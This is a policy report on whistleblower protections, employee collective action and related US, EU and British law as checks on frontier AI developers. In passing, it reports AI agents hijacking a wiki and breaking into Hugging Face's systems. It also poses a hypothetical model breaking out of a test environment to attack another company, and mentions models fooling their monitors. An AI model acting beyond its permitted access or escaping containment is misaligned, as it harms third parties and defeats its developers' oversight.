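# Whistleblower protections and employee collective action as checks on AI developers

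## What employees of AI developers can reveal and what they can refuse

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their employees can act as a check on them by revealing what the company is doing or by refusing together to do it. Whistleblower protections are laws that forbid employers to punish people who report wrongdoing or danger at work. Employee collective action is joint action by workers to press a demand on an employer, and it ranges from open letters to strikes.

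AI developers can have few employees relative to their revenue. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and had about 5,300 employees on September 30, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Many more people work for the firms and agencies around these companies, including contractors, data workers who write and grade training examples, outside evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities, and employees of chip makers and data centre operators.

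### What insiders see

Regulators and the public learn about AI models mainly from what developers choose to publish or have to report. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, cite an index that scored 14 large developers on openness in 2024. The average score was 32% for the sources of training data, 31% for measures against risk and 15% for what happens once a model is in use. New laws have since forced more reporting, so those figures are out of date, but developers still largely decide when outsiders hear about an accident. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had hijacked a German wiki site, but kept quiet until independent researchers revealed it.

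Outsiders know very little about the models that developers run in-house. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that the most advanced systems exist first inside the company that trains them, and that some may never leave it. Staff use such models to write code, produce training data and do AI research. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list what a regulator would want to know about them, including how long the models work without a human steering them, what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tested if the model can fool the software that monitors it. They ask the same questions about models that are also available to the public, because a model may have wider permissions and more dangerous jobs inside the company than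 outside. Engineers on the relevant teams learn the answers in their daily work.

Nobody sees the whole, though, and what people can withhold differs as much as what they know.

| Group | What its members can see | What they can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | Training runs, abilities of unreleased models, how much work AI already does | Progress on the next model |
| Safety and security staff | Test results, incidents, departures from the company's written safety policy | Tests and approvals before a release |
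| Contractors | The project that hired them, sometimes in full detail | Specialised or overflow work |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever the developer opens to them, often for days or weeks | An independent assessment |
| Data workers | The examples and ratings that shape a model's behaviour | Human-made training data |
| Chip and data-centre workers | How much computing capacity goes where, and when | New capacity, repairs, operation |

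Safety staff probably know the most about a model's dangers, but if they stop work, the company may simply release the model with less testing. A refusal by the people who run the training would disrupt the development of the model itself.

Outside evaluators depend on the developer for access. Charnock and colleagues report that a staff member of METR, an independent evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. According to Nolan, OpenAI gave METR and another group, Redwood Research, six days of access after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and critics thought the time and access too limited. Bommasani and colleagues say that readers of an outside evaluation need to know whether the developer paid for it and what the contract let the evaluator disclose.

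### Why employers keep it confidential

Developers have commercial and security reasons for secrecy, even when they have no wrongdoing to hide. A rival who learns how a company divides its compute (the computing power that trains and runs models) can infer its research strategy, or learn of a new model well before release. Someone who knows exactly how a safeguard works can evade it more easily, and Charnock and colleagues extend this concern to misaligned models, which are AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Developers therefore use non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts in which employees agree not to reveal their employer's confidential information.

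Trust within teams also matters, because people write franker incident reports and argue more openly when they do not expect to read their words in a newspaper. Employers and staff can draw opposite conclusions from this. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" when it defended its dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026, while the researchers denied misconduct and warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that fear of breaking an NDA can also silence staff in front of reviewers whom the company invited.

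A company may also have less respectable motives for secrecy. It may want to hide how little human oversight its models get because the news would attract regulators. The same NDA covers both trade secrets and embarrassing facts, so it is hard for an outsider to tell which the company is protecting.

The strength of the legitimate reasons for secrecy depends on who receives the information. Bommasani and colleagues argue that publishing facts competitors already know does little harm, and that sensitive commercial facts can go to a government agency that keeps them safe. Trade secrecy is therefore a much better argument against a post on social media than against a confidential report to a regulator.

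### Whistleblowing, leaking, dissent and resignation

Most researchers take their definition of whistleblowing from *Organizational Dissidence*, a 1985 paper by the management scholars Near and Miceli. The paper defines it as the disclosure, by present or former members of an organisation, of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under their employer's control, to someone who may be able to act on them. Whistleblowers lack the authority to stop the practice alone. They may report it to someone inside the company (internal disclosure), an authority (external disclosure) or the press and public (public disclosure). Some scholars don't count internal reports as whistleblowing, but Near and Miceli do, at least when the employee goes past the immediate supervisor, because that already challenges the company's chain of command.

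The words "immoral or illegitimate" matter a good deal for AI because a developer that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may break no law, as Bommasani and colleagues observe. Many existing protections centre on violations of law. A protected disclosure is one for which the law forbids the employer to punish the person who made it, so the term is narrower than whistleblowing, and its limits vary between statutes in different places. Retaliation is the punishment itself, such as dismissal, demotion, blacklisting or some other harm.

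The sociologist William De Maria defines a whistleblower more strictly in *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters* (2008), as someone who acts alone, mainly for the public good, and suffers for it. Many whistleblowers do suffer, but requiring suffering makes the definition useless for judging protections, because nobody fully protected by a law would count as a whistleblower.

Leaking is the release of confidential information without permission, usually to journalists and for any motive. An engineer who sends a reporter proof of a concealed accident is both leaking and whistleblowing, while one who sends a product's launch date is only leaking. Internal dissent is disagreement with a decision that the employer has the right to make. Near and Miceli distinguish it from whistleblowing by whether the practice is legitimate. An employee who proposes improvements to a lawful and accepted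 practice is dissenting, but one who reports a practice outside the company's rightful authority is whistleblowing. This distinction is hard to apply in AI, where people may disagree about whether a release schedule is hasty or reckless and have few settled standards for deciding.

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished "exit", leaving an organisation, from "voice", trying to change it by speaking. A researcher who resigns publicly does both, but the resignation is whistleblowing only if the researcher reveals a practice. A regulator learns very little from "I no longer trust the leadership". Resigning also has a disadvantage for everyone else, because the researcher no longer sees new test results.

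### Forms of collective action

De Maria distinguishes whistleblowing from protest by whether one person discloses or a group mobilises. Forms of group action differ in what the employer loses.

Open letters and petitions do not interrupt a developer's work, but they do some damage to its reputation. International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) describes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google joining public campaigns of this sort to influence policy. A walkout stops work for a few hours and attracts press coverage. Jointly refusing a particular task goes further and can delay one product or contract while other work continues. In a strike, a group stops all its work until the employer makes an acceptable offer. Employees who resign together withdraw their work permanently and may take their skills to a competitor.

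This order is only rough. Ten people who keep a training run going could do more damage by refusing one task than a thousand colleagues could by striking for a day. The effect of a threat depends on how seriously the employer takes it.

Union bargaining is more an ongoing arrangement than a single act. Union recognition legally obliges an employer to bargain with a union for a defined group of workers, and the possibility of a strike usually gives the union leverage. Workers at a supplier may also stop work to support workers in a dispute at the developer, which is called secondary action.

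### Two chains of conditions

A disclosure can restrain a developer only if someone notices the problem and reports it, others believe the report, and the information reaches a body with the power to act.

Wrongdoing is hard to notice when the evidence is a handful of strange entries in a log. Near and Miceli expect people to judge a practice wrongful when the evidence is unambiguous and the practice conflicts with their own values or the organisation's. Whether they then report it depends on how serious it looks, whether they know where to report it, what other jobs are open to them, and above all whether reporting seems likely to help. In a 1981 survey of American federal employees that Near and Miceli cite, about 80% ranked the effectiveness of reporting among the two considerations that mattered most, while about 40% ranked protection from retaliation there. Those employees were in a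 very different position from AI researchers who hold company shares today, but the result suggests that fear is not the only obstacle to reporting.

To be believed, an employee usually needs documents, which the NDA covers, or a recipient expert enough to judge the report without them. A recipient who believes the report may still lack the power to act on it. A journalist can embarrass a company and an outside safety group can analyse its conduct, but neither can order it to stop. Senior managers can, which is why an internal report sometimes suffices. In Near and Miceli's model, the organisation then decides whether to halt the practice and whether to punish the person who reported it, and it can do both.

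Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined 30 cases drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers in many industries. At least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders. Half made their first report outside the organisation, and over 80% made their last report outside it. Employers retaliated in 57–67% of the cases. Because the sample contains only well-known disclosures that succeeded, it cannot show at what stage other disclosures fail.

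Whistleblowing works as a check only if an employee notices a danger and reports it, and the recipient believes the report and has the power to act on it. If, for illustration, each of these four steps succeeds 80% of the time once the earlier ones have, all four succeed about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). A law that led every employee who noticed a danger to report it would raise that only to about 51%, because the other three steps could still fail.

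Withholding work is effective only if enough people join, the employer needs the work now, and it cannot replace them soon. A group's leverage is the disruption it can cause before the employer can replace it. Labour researchers call this structural power. *The power resources approach* (Schmalz, 2025) distinguishes it from associational, institutional and societal power, which come roughly from organisation, legal rights and allies, respectively. Structural power may come from scarce skills or from a position where one stoppage halts everyone else's work. The people who maintain a large computing cluster may have the second kind even if their skills are fairly common.

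*The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) described unions for AI workers as promising because the workers' specialised skills are hard to replace. That premise was reasonable in 2021, but it needs checking again because by 2026 Anthropic was reporting that one of its models made staff about four times as productive on average.

Even a strike with solid majority support can fail if it is badly timed. If a developer can reassign people within two weeks and its next deadline is two months off, a strike by half the research staff may do it little harm. The same strike in the last days before a release could do it serious harm. Here too, one weakness is enough to make a strike fail, whether replacements are ready despite full participation or too few irreplaceable people join.

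An employee with good evidence can make a disclosure alone, but a refusal to work usually needs a group to be effective because the employer can replace one person. A refusal does, however, put pressure on the employer directly, without a regulator. Disclosures and refusals can also lead to each other. Employees cannot refuse to take part in something they do not know about, so a stoppage over safety will often begin with a disclosure. De Maria describes people moving back and forth between reporting alone and protesting as a group.

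We need evidence on how often every step in either chain succeeds at a frontier AI developer, and on which step usually fails when the chain breaks.

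## Models of when employees speak and when stopping work succeeds

An employee who has found a danger and knows where to report it still has to decide whether to do so. The simplest model of that decision compares the good the employee expects from the report with the personal loss the employee expects to suffer:

speak if B > q × (L − s × R)

B is the most the employee would pay to bring about the expected good. The employer retaliates with probability q, and retaliation costs the employee L. The employee can then bring a legal claim, which succeeds with probability s and pays a remedy of R after legal fees.

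A hypothetical engineer would lose $3 million in pay and company shares if dismissed. The engineer puts the chance of retaliation at 50% and the chance of winning a claim at 40%. A court would award $1 million, because the remedy covers lost salary but not lost shares. The expected loss is 0.5 × ($3m − 0.4 × $1m), or $1.3 million. Without legal protection it would be $1.5 million, so the right to sue reduces the expected loss by only about 13%.

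| Situation | q | s | R | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.5 | – | – | $1.5m |
| Remedy covers salary only | 0.5 | 0.4 | $1m | $1.3m |
| Same remedy, claims easier to win | 0.5 | 0.6 | $1m | $1.2m |
| Remedy also covers shares | 0.5 | 0.4 | $3m | $0.9m |
| Remedy covers shares, claims easier to win | 0.5 | 0.6 | $3m | $0.6m |
| Remedy covers salary only, retaliation half as likely | 0.25 | 0.4 | $1m | $0.65m |

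Because s and R are multiplied, raising one helps little when the other is low. Raising the chance of winning from 40% to 60% saves the engineer $0.1 million when the remedy is $1 million and $0.3 million when it is $3 million. A law that makes retaliation easier to prove but excludes shares from the remedy therefore does little for people whose wealth is mostly in shares.

Halving the chance of retaliation does almost as much as both legal improvements together. Reporting channels that hide the employee's identity lower this chance, and some survey methods alter a few answers at random so that an employer cannot tell who really made an accusation. A large remedy may also lower q, since the employer has to pay it, but the table leaves that effect out.

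Compared with the salary-only remedy, the best law in the table cuts the engineer's expected loss by more than half, but it cuts the chance of losing the whole $3 million by only a third, from 30% to 20%. The engineer now has an 80% chance of losing nothing, but someone with a mortgage may care mainly about the chance of losing everything.

Protection cannot help if B is small. Suppose the engineer would give up $2 million to have the danger removed. If a report has a 50% chance of removing it, B is $1 million, and the engineer speaks under the best law but not under the salary-only one. If the report goes to an agency with few powers and has a 20% chance of removing the danger, B is $400,000, and the engineer keeps quiet under either law. This fits the old survey of American federal employees, who ranked the effectiveness of reporting above protection from retaliation.

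### Rewards and false reports

Some governments go beyond compensating whistleblowers for their losses and pay them for information. *Of Snitches and Riches* (Givati 2017) describes two American programmes. The tax authority pays whistleblowers 15–30% of what it collects from their information, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays 10–30% of the penalties. One tax whistleblower, Bradley Birkenfeld, received $104 million.

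A reward adds to the left side of the formula. If the engineer's report had a 10% chance of leading to a penalty, a reward of $13 million would offset the expected loss of $1.3 million, even for someone who cared nothing about the danger. If the reward were 10–30% of the penalty, the penalty would have to be between $43 million and $130 million. Securities fraud can lead to penalties that large, but a developer that has broken only its own safety policy may face no penalty. A reward scheme for AI would need either new penalties or fixed payments.

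Givati models the smallest reward that would deter a company from breaking the law. The reward has to be larger when the whistleblower has more to lose, so young employees of a start-up may need more than car workers close to retirement, who have fewer future earnings at risk. It also has to be larger when true reports often fail, for example because the agency has too many cases, since people are reluctant to take risks that may gain them nothing.

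Another result is that minor violations may call for larger rewards than serious ones. A company that gains $2 million by breaking a rule and faces a $10 million fine will obey only if the violation raises its chance of punishment by more than 20 percentage points. If the fine is $4 million, the increase must exceed 50 points. Where the law sets low fines, more employees must come forward to achieve the same deterrence.

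Critics object that both protection and rewards attract false or opportunistic reports. A poor performer who expects dismissal can file a complaint and later call the dismissal retaliation, and a reward gives even a contented employee a reason to invent an allegation. Fabricated reports do more harm than merely opportunistic ones, which may still be true and useful. Fabrication wastes investigators' time and weakens deterrence, because a company that may be punished on false evidence anyway has less reason to follow the rules. If an honest company runs a 10% risk of the $10 million fine, a dishonest one must run a risk of more than 30% before breaking the rule becomes unprofitable.

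Givati concludes that the reward should then go up, because a higher reward increases true reports by more than false ones. This is plausible for tax fraud, where an insider can hand over bank records. It is less plausible for a claim that an AI model is dangerous, because two competent people may read the same test results differently, and an employee could exploit that uncertainty to make a false report. *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati 2016), an earlier model, compares rewards with employing investigators and finds that rewards are better when the risk of false reports is small. Punishing people for reports they know to be false would reduce that risk, but it would also frighten honest employees who cannot prove what they saw, unless courts can reliably tell lies from mistakes.

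Heyes and Kapur (2009), in *An economic model of whistle-blower policy*, ask how readily a regulator should act on tips and how severely it should punish the companies it catches through them. They model how people would behave under rival psychological theories of why they report, and work out the best policy for each. The best policy depends on the motive, but in general the regulator should neither impose the highest possible penalties nor routinely pursue every complaint, even if pursuing complaints costs nothing.

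The effect of a fine on reporting could depend on the employee's motives. An employee who is fond of colleagues may hesitate to report if the fine would bankrupt the company, while one with a grudge would find the same fine attractive. A regulator that pursues every report also encourages complaints that have little to do with the company's conduct. This complicates AI policy because employees who fear a catastrophe, dislike their managers or hope for a payment may all send the regulator similar reports.

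Rewards for reporting to a regulator can also affect internal reporting. In a model by Iwasaki (2025), employees can report inside the company, which helps prevent the offence, or to a regulator, which deters it through the threat of sanctions. As the reward grows, internal reporting first becomes more likely, then less likely, and finally stops. A moderate reward probably gives managers a reason to listen to employees before the regulator hears of the problem, while a very large one gives employees a reason to bypass managers. Losing internal warnings is a serious drawback where the harm may be irreversible.

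Employers can also try to avoid hiring potential whistleblowers. *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire* (De Mot and Mungan, 2024) models companies that choose between job candidates partly by how likely they are to become whistleblowers, at the expense of productivity. An AI developer that did this might turn away the applicants who had written most about safety, and so miss some of the people best able to recognise a danger.

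### Leaving or joining in

An unhappy employee can also leave. Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) treats loyalty as the attachment that keeps people in an organisation they could leave, which makes them more likely to complain. When leaving is easy, an organisation can lose its critics. Hirschman thought public school officials might even welcome the quiet after dissatisfied parents moved their children to private schools. Managers at an AI developer might feel similarly when a dissatisfied safety researcher leaves for a rival.

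Exit can also strengthen voice, because an employer has more reason to listen to people it is afraid of losing. In *Taking Voice Seriously*, the political scientist Schoppa argues that theorists who think power comes only from being able to leave easily ignore how limited exits push people towards collective action. Shares that employees forfeit on leaving an AI developer could therefore increase what each person stands to lose from retaliation, but also keep together people who might otherwise have left one at a time.

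Whether employees act together depends on what each expects the others to do. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gives every person a threshold, which is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining start to outweigh the drawbacks. Granovetter mentions strikes as an application, since being one of a few strikers is risky. He expects teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it.

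Under the expected-loss formula, each signatory risks less as more people sign if the company can dismiss only a few of them. This may be one reason why thresholds exist. Suppose the invented company can dismiss only five people, whom it picks at random from those who sign a letter. With ten signatories, each faces a 50% chance of dismissal and, under the salary-only remedy, an expected loss of $1.3 million. With a hundred, the chance is 5% and the expected loss is $0.13 million.

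Granovetter's best-known example is a crowd of 100 people who may start a riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already have joined before they will, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99 with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 acts alone, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and those two bring in the next, until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still acts but nobody follows. A newspaper would report a mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although the crowds differ in only one person's threshold.

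Granovetter's general rule is r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of the group that has joined by time t and F(x) is the share with thresholds at or below x. Participation stops changing when F(r) = r. If thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25, the number of participants rises gradually to about six as the standard deviation approaches about 12.2, and a slight further increase in the standard deviation makes it jump to nearly 100.

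Chance also affects how many people take part. If crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with the evenly spread thresholds of the first example, more than half of them will produce either no participants or one, because they lack someone with threshold 0 or someone with threshold 1. If an AI developer's staff never protest, they may therefore be content, or they may be unhappy but have nobody willing to go second. A new protection that lowers one person's threshold could have no visible effect at one company and start a walkout at another.

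People also pay more attention to colleagues they know. Granovetter imagines someone with a threshold of 50% in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 have joined. If 15 of this person's 20 friends are among the 48, and each friend counts twice, the share that has joined looks like 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, so the person joins. But friendships can also keep participation from spreading. In simulations of the group with thresholds from 0 to 99, most of the friendship patterns that Granovetter's colleague tried usually ended with one participant instead of 100.

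Resignations make gaps in the sequence of thresholds more likely. Employees with low thresholds may well be the ones most willing to resign over a disagreement. If the person with threshold 1 leaves, the first person acts alone, and the other 98 may never learn how close they were to joining.

Organisers can get round such a gap with a letter that stays secret until enough people have signed. Suppose the second crowd is a company's staff. If they signed openly, only one person would sign. If an organiser instead promises to publish the letter only when it has 50 names, anyone willing to act alongside 49 others can sign safely. Exactly 50 people have thresholds of 49 or below, so the letter is published, and the remaining 50 then join one after another.

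In that example, a single refusal would leave the letter one name short. A sensible organiser would want to know roughly how many people are willing to sign before choosing the required number of signatures. A low number deters cautious people, who fear being part of a small group, but a high one may never be reached. The signatories must also trust the organiser to keep their names secret, because a leaked list of 30 names would let the employer target those people before enough others had signed to protect them. Even if the names stay secret, some people who agree with the letter will prefer to let others take the risk.

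### What decides a stoppage

Having enough participants does not make a strike succeed, because the employer can wait. Its loss from waiting is roughly

D × (T − K)

where D is the loss per day once the company feels the absence, T is the number of days before replacements can do the work, and K is the number of days it can manage on what it has in stock. If the strikers will run out of money or resolve before T, their last day replaces T. An employer that cares only about cost gives in when this loss exceeds the cost of the demand.

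Suppose employees of a hypothetical AI developer strike to delay a release, and the delay would cost the company $100 million. The company can manage without them for 10 days, then loses $5 million a day until it replaces them, 40 days after the strike begins. Outlasting the strike would cost $150 million, so the company agrees to the delay. If it could replace them in 25 days, outlasting the strike would cost only $75 million, and it would refuse. The cost would also be $75 million if replacement still took 40 days but the company could manage without them for 25 days instead of 10, or if the strikers could hold out for only 25 days.

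During a strike, a car maker can draw on its stocks of finished cars and spare parts. An AI developer's stocks are mostly models it has already trained, which can keep earning money while its researchers are on strike, though the developer may fall behind its rivals. A stoppage by the people who keep those models running would hurt the developer much sooner.

The strikers also lose money. At $3,000 a day each, 200 of them would lose $24 million in 40 days, or $120,000 per person, and they might also be fired. Workers who strike for higher pay may earn some of that back, but those who strike over a danger to the public get only a tiny share of the benefit, so they depend more on conviction or a strike fund.

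If both sides agreed on all these numbers, they could settle on the first day and avoid the cost of a strike. A long strike is often a sign that the two sides disagree about how soon each will give up. A credible threat to strike may also win a concession before anyone stops work, in which case strike statistics don't include the dispute.

The sociologist Wright (2000), in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, distinguished between associational power, which workers gain by organising, and structural power, which comes from their place in the economy. Silver (2003), in *Forces of Labor*, refers to the two forms of structural power as marketplace bargaining power and workplace bargaining power. Marketplace power can come from scarce skills, low unemployment or an income other than wages. Workplace power comes from a key position in production.

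These kinds of power affect different parts of the calculation. Organisation brings in more strikers and pays them for longer. Scarce skills make strikers slower to replace. A key position raises the company's daily loss and makes the loss begin sooner, especially where the company keeps little in stock. Silver gives the example of just-in-time production, in which factories receive parts only shortly before using them. Railway strikes have therefore brought whole corporations to a standstill.

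The same change in technology can weaken one kind of worker power and strengthen another. Silver recounts that early observers of assembly-line production expected it to destroy the labour movement, because it made craft skills obsolete and allowed employers to hire people with no industrial experience. It reduced workers' marketplace power, but it also let a few well-placed activists stop an entire plant, and mass-production unions later became strong. Automating AI research could have similarly mixed effects on the power of staff.

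A key position also changes the threshold problem. If ten people can halt a company's computing cluster, a stoppage depends on their thresholds rather than those of the other thousand employees. Ten people can talk privately and learn who is willing. But they are also easy to identify and punish, and if they have no wider organisation behind them, the company may need to replace only those ten.

Wright argues that workers' power harms employers' interests up to a point, because it limits what employers can decide alone, but that beyond this point it can benefit them by helping them solve problems of cooperation in matters such as training and productivity. A comparable case in AI would be several developers that each want more time for testing but fear being overtaken. A staff organisation strong enough to impose the same delay on all of them could give them that time, which none could safely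 take alone. An organisation that was strong at only one company would mostly help that company's rivals.

### What the models cannot show

Each of these models depends on numbers that must be estimated separately. The engineer's 50% chance of retaliation and the developer's 40 days to replace its staff are made up, and modest changes to them reverse the result. Employees do not know the real values either, and a frightening story about one colleague may influence them more than an accurate statistic would.

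The models also take people's motives as given. Granovetter says he starts from preferences without explaining where they come from, and he assumes people have complete information. In a survey of more than 42,000 American government employees, moral concerns predicted reporting better than fear of reprisal did, according to Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality*. Making B larger lets the formula account for this, but the formula will then fit almost any decision after the event and give little help in predicting who will speak.

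In a laboratory experiment, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020, *Whistleblower Protection*) found that protecting whistleblowers increased reporting but did not bring the improvements in detection and deterrence that their model had predicted.

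## Which disclosures the law protects in the United States, the European Union and Britain

A right to sue for retaliation helps only employees whose reports the law covers. Other employees have almost no chance of winning, however generous the remedy.

Most whistleblower laws cover reports that an employer has broken the law. Far fewer cover reports of dangerous but legal conduct, and much of the conduct that worries AI researchers is still legal. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal research group, describes safety tests showing that a model can, with a little coaxing, give very effective help to someone making a biological weapon. If no rule prohibits the company from releasing that model, a tester who alerts the government has no violation to report.

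Suppose an engineer at an AI developer foresees that a model in a cybersecurity test could break out of the test environment and attack another company. No law forbids the test. The engineer warns a manager, gets no answer and writes to a government agency. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) discuss a nearly identical case, based on the OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face's systems. They consider it unclear whether current American law would protect the employee.

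Whether the law protects a disclosure depends on who makes it, what it reports and who receives it. The strength of that protection depends on how the employee must prove retaliation and what a court can award. Many American laws use the contributing-factor standard, under which the employee need only show that the report played some part in the employer's action. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

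The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S.1792, is still a bill. Its sponsors wrote it for people in the engineer's position.

| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Proof of retaliation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees of any employer | Violations of federal, state or local law | Government agencies; managers; colleagues with power to investigate | Contributing factor, presumed within 90 days of the report | Reinstatement, damages, legal fees, penalty of up to $10,000 |
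| California SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Violations of SB 53; dangers from a catastrophic risk | State attorney general; federal authorities; managers; some colleagues | Contributing factor | Court orders against retaliation, legal fees, other remedies under state law |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors; public bodies, usually after trying a supervisor | Ordinary proof that the report caused the punishment | Reinstatement, back pay, legal fees, penalty of up to $10,000, sometimes punitive damages |
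| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of listed companies, their subsidiaries and contractors | Fraud; violations of securities rules | Federal agencies; Congress; managers | Contributing factor | Reinstatement, back pay, other losses |
| Dodd-Frank Act | Employees who report to the securities regulator | Violations of securities law | The securities regulator | Usually stricter than contributing factor | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal fees |
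| S.1792 (bill) | Employees and contractors, present and former | Violations of federal law involving AI; mishandled dangers; lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI | Regulators; law enforcement; Congress; managers | Contributing factor | Reinstatement, double back pay, other losses, legal fees |
| EU Directive 2019/1937 with Article 87 of the AI Act | Almost anyone who learns of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act and of EU law in listed fields | Internal channels; authorities; the public under some conditions | Employer must prove that it had another reason | Full compensation and interim relief under national law |
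| Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 | Employees, agency workers and some contractors | Crimes; breaches of legal obligations; dangers to health, safety or the environment; cover-ups | Employer; listed regulators; others under stricter conditions | Main reason for a dismissal; material influence on lesser harm | Reinstatement or uncapped compensation, interim relief |

### California

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code covers most people who work on frontier models, because most of the companies have their headquarters in the state. It protects employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law, even if they turn out to be wrong. It also bars employers from punishing employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity.

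It doesn't help the engineer, because nothing illegal has happened. A lawyer could argue that the break-out would be a crime, but hacking laws generally punish people who mean to enter a computer without permission, and nobody at the company means the model to do that. American courts also let some employees sue over a dismissal that violates a clear public policy, but LawAI notes that employees have great difficulty predicting whether a particular court will accept such a claim.

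SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some reports of danger, but only when they come from a small group of employees. They must work for a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents". Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student writing for the blog OnLabor, finds it unclear who fits that description. An engineer who secures the test environment probably does, but a colleague who trains the model and notices a security flaw in that environment may not. Contractors and outside auditors certainly do not.

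The danger they report must result from a "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also occur in one of a few ways, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. The hypothetical break-out would happen in one of these ways but would probably be too small. An attack that did $50 million of damage and injured nobody would reach only a twentieth of the property-damage threshold, so SB 53 would protect the engineer only if they had reason to fear something far worse.

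SB 53 may protect more people indirectly. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A large developer that ignores its own framework therefore violates California law, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a violation of state law, whatever their job. If a company commits in its framework to running dangerous tests only on isolated computers, and the engineer knows that those computers have an internet connection, the engineer can report a violation. But a company can avoid much of this exposure by writing a vaguer framework.

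Winshell (2025) says in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. An earlier version, which LawAI analysed, covered considerably more people, including contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers. Other changes somewhat improved protection for the employees still covered. The legislature lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50 and extended a ban on company policies that prevent reporting to include contracts, so a developer can't use individual NDAs to prevent it.

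Developers above the revenue threshold must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, send the reporting employee monthly updates on any investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Anonymity makes retaliation less likely, but it works less well for specialised teams. If only three people knew about a hole in the test environment, a report about it will largely identify its author.

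### New York and Illinois

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees in any industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if it breaks no law. Illinois has a similar rule for employees who report such a danger in good faith, according to LawAI, although Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among the states.

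The engineer would have a much better case in New York than in California, though not a certain one. An attack that disabled a hospital's software would clearly threaten public health, but Section 740 doesn't mention property, which might be all that is threatened when an attack steals files from a software company. New York also expects employees to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before they go to a public body, with exceptions for imminent and serious dangers, and the engineer has already made that effort.

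New York's RAISE Act places safety duties on large AI developers from January 2027. The Act does not itself ban retaliation, but employees can report breaches of those duties under Section 740.

### Federal laws already in force

The United States has no general federal law that protects whistleblowers in private companies. Congress has instead passed separate laws for railways, food producers, finance and other industries, often after a scandal. For federal protection, employees of AI companies have to show that their concerns fall under one of these laws.

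Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the energy company Enron collapsed. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* suggests that the act may protect employees of listed companies with AI products if they report fraud or a violation of securities rules. If the engineer's company had assured investors that its test environment was secure while knowing that it was not, the engineer could report the false assurance under the act. If the company had told investors nothing, the act would not cover a report of the same security flaw.

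The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, also covers unlisted companies. It provides for double the lost wages, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that it protects only people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An employee who tells a manager and is fired before reporting to the SEC therefore gets nothing under the Act. The other laws in the table protect internal reports.

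SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids companies to impede people from contacting the SEC about possible violations of securities law, for example by threatening to enforce an NDA. The SEC can punish a company for such a contract before anyone has reported anything, even if the contract has never stopped anyone from doing so. Most other whistleblower laws let an employee challenge an NDA only after speaking up, by which time the NDA has already deterred more cautious colleagues.

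Employees of federal contractors may have a better option. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites the contractors' law as a precedent for protecting people who inspect somebody else's work. The law is also relevant to developers that sell AI to federal agencies, because it protects a contractor's employees who tell Congress, an inspector general or a responsible manager about, among other things, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. How closely the danger must relate to the federal contract is debatable, so an engineer testing a model would have a stronger claim if the government had ordered it. Congress may soon extend the law. According to Newsroom America, a Senate bill on whistleblower protections for contractors was on the House's agenda for November 30, 2026.

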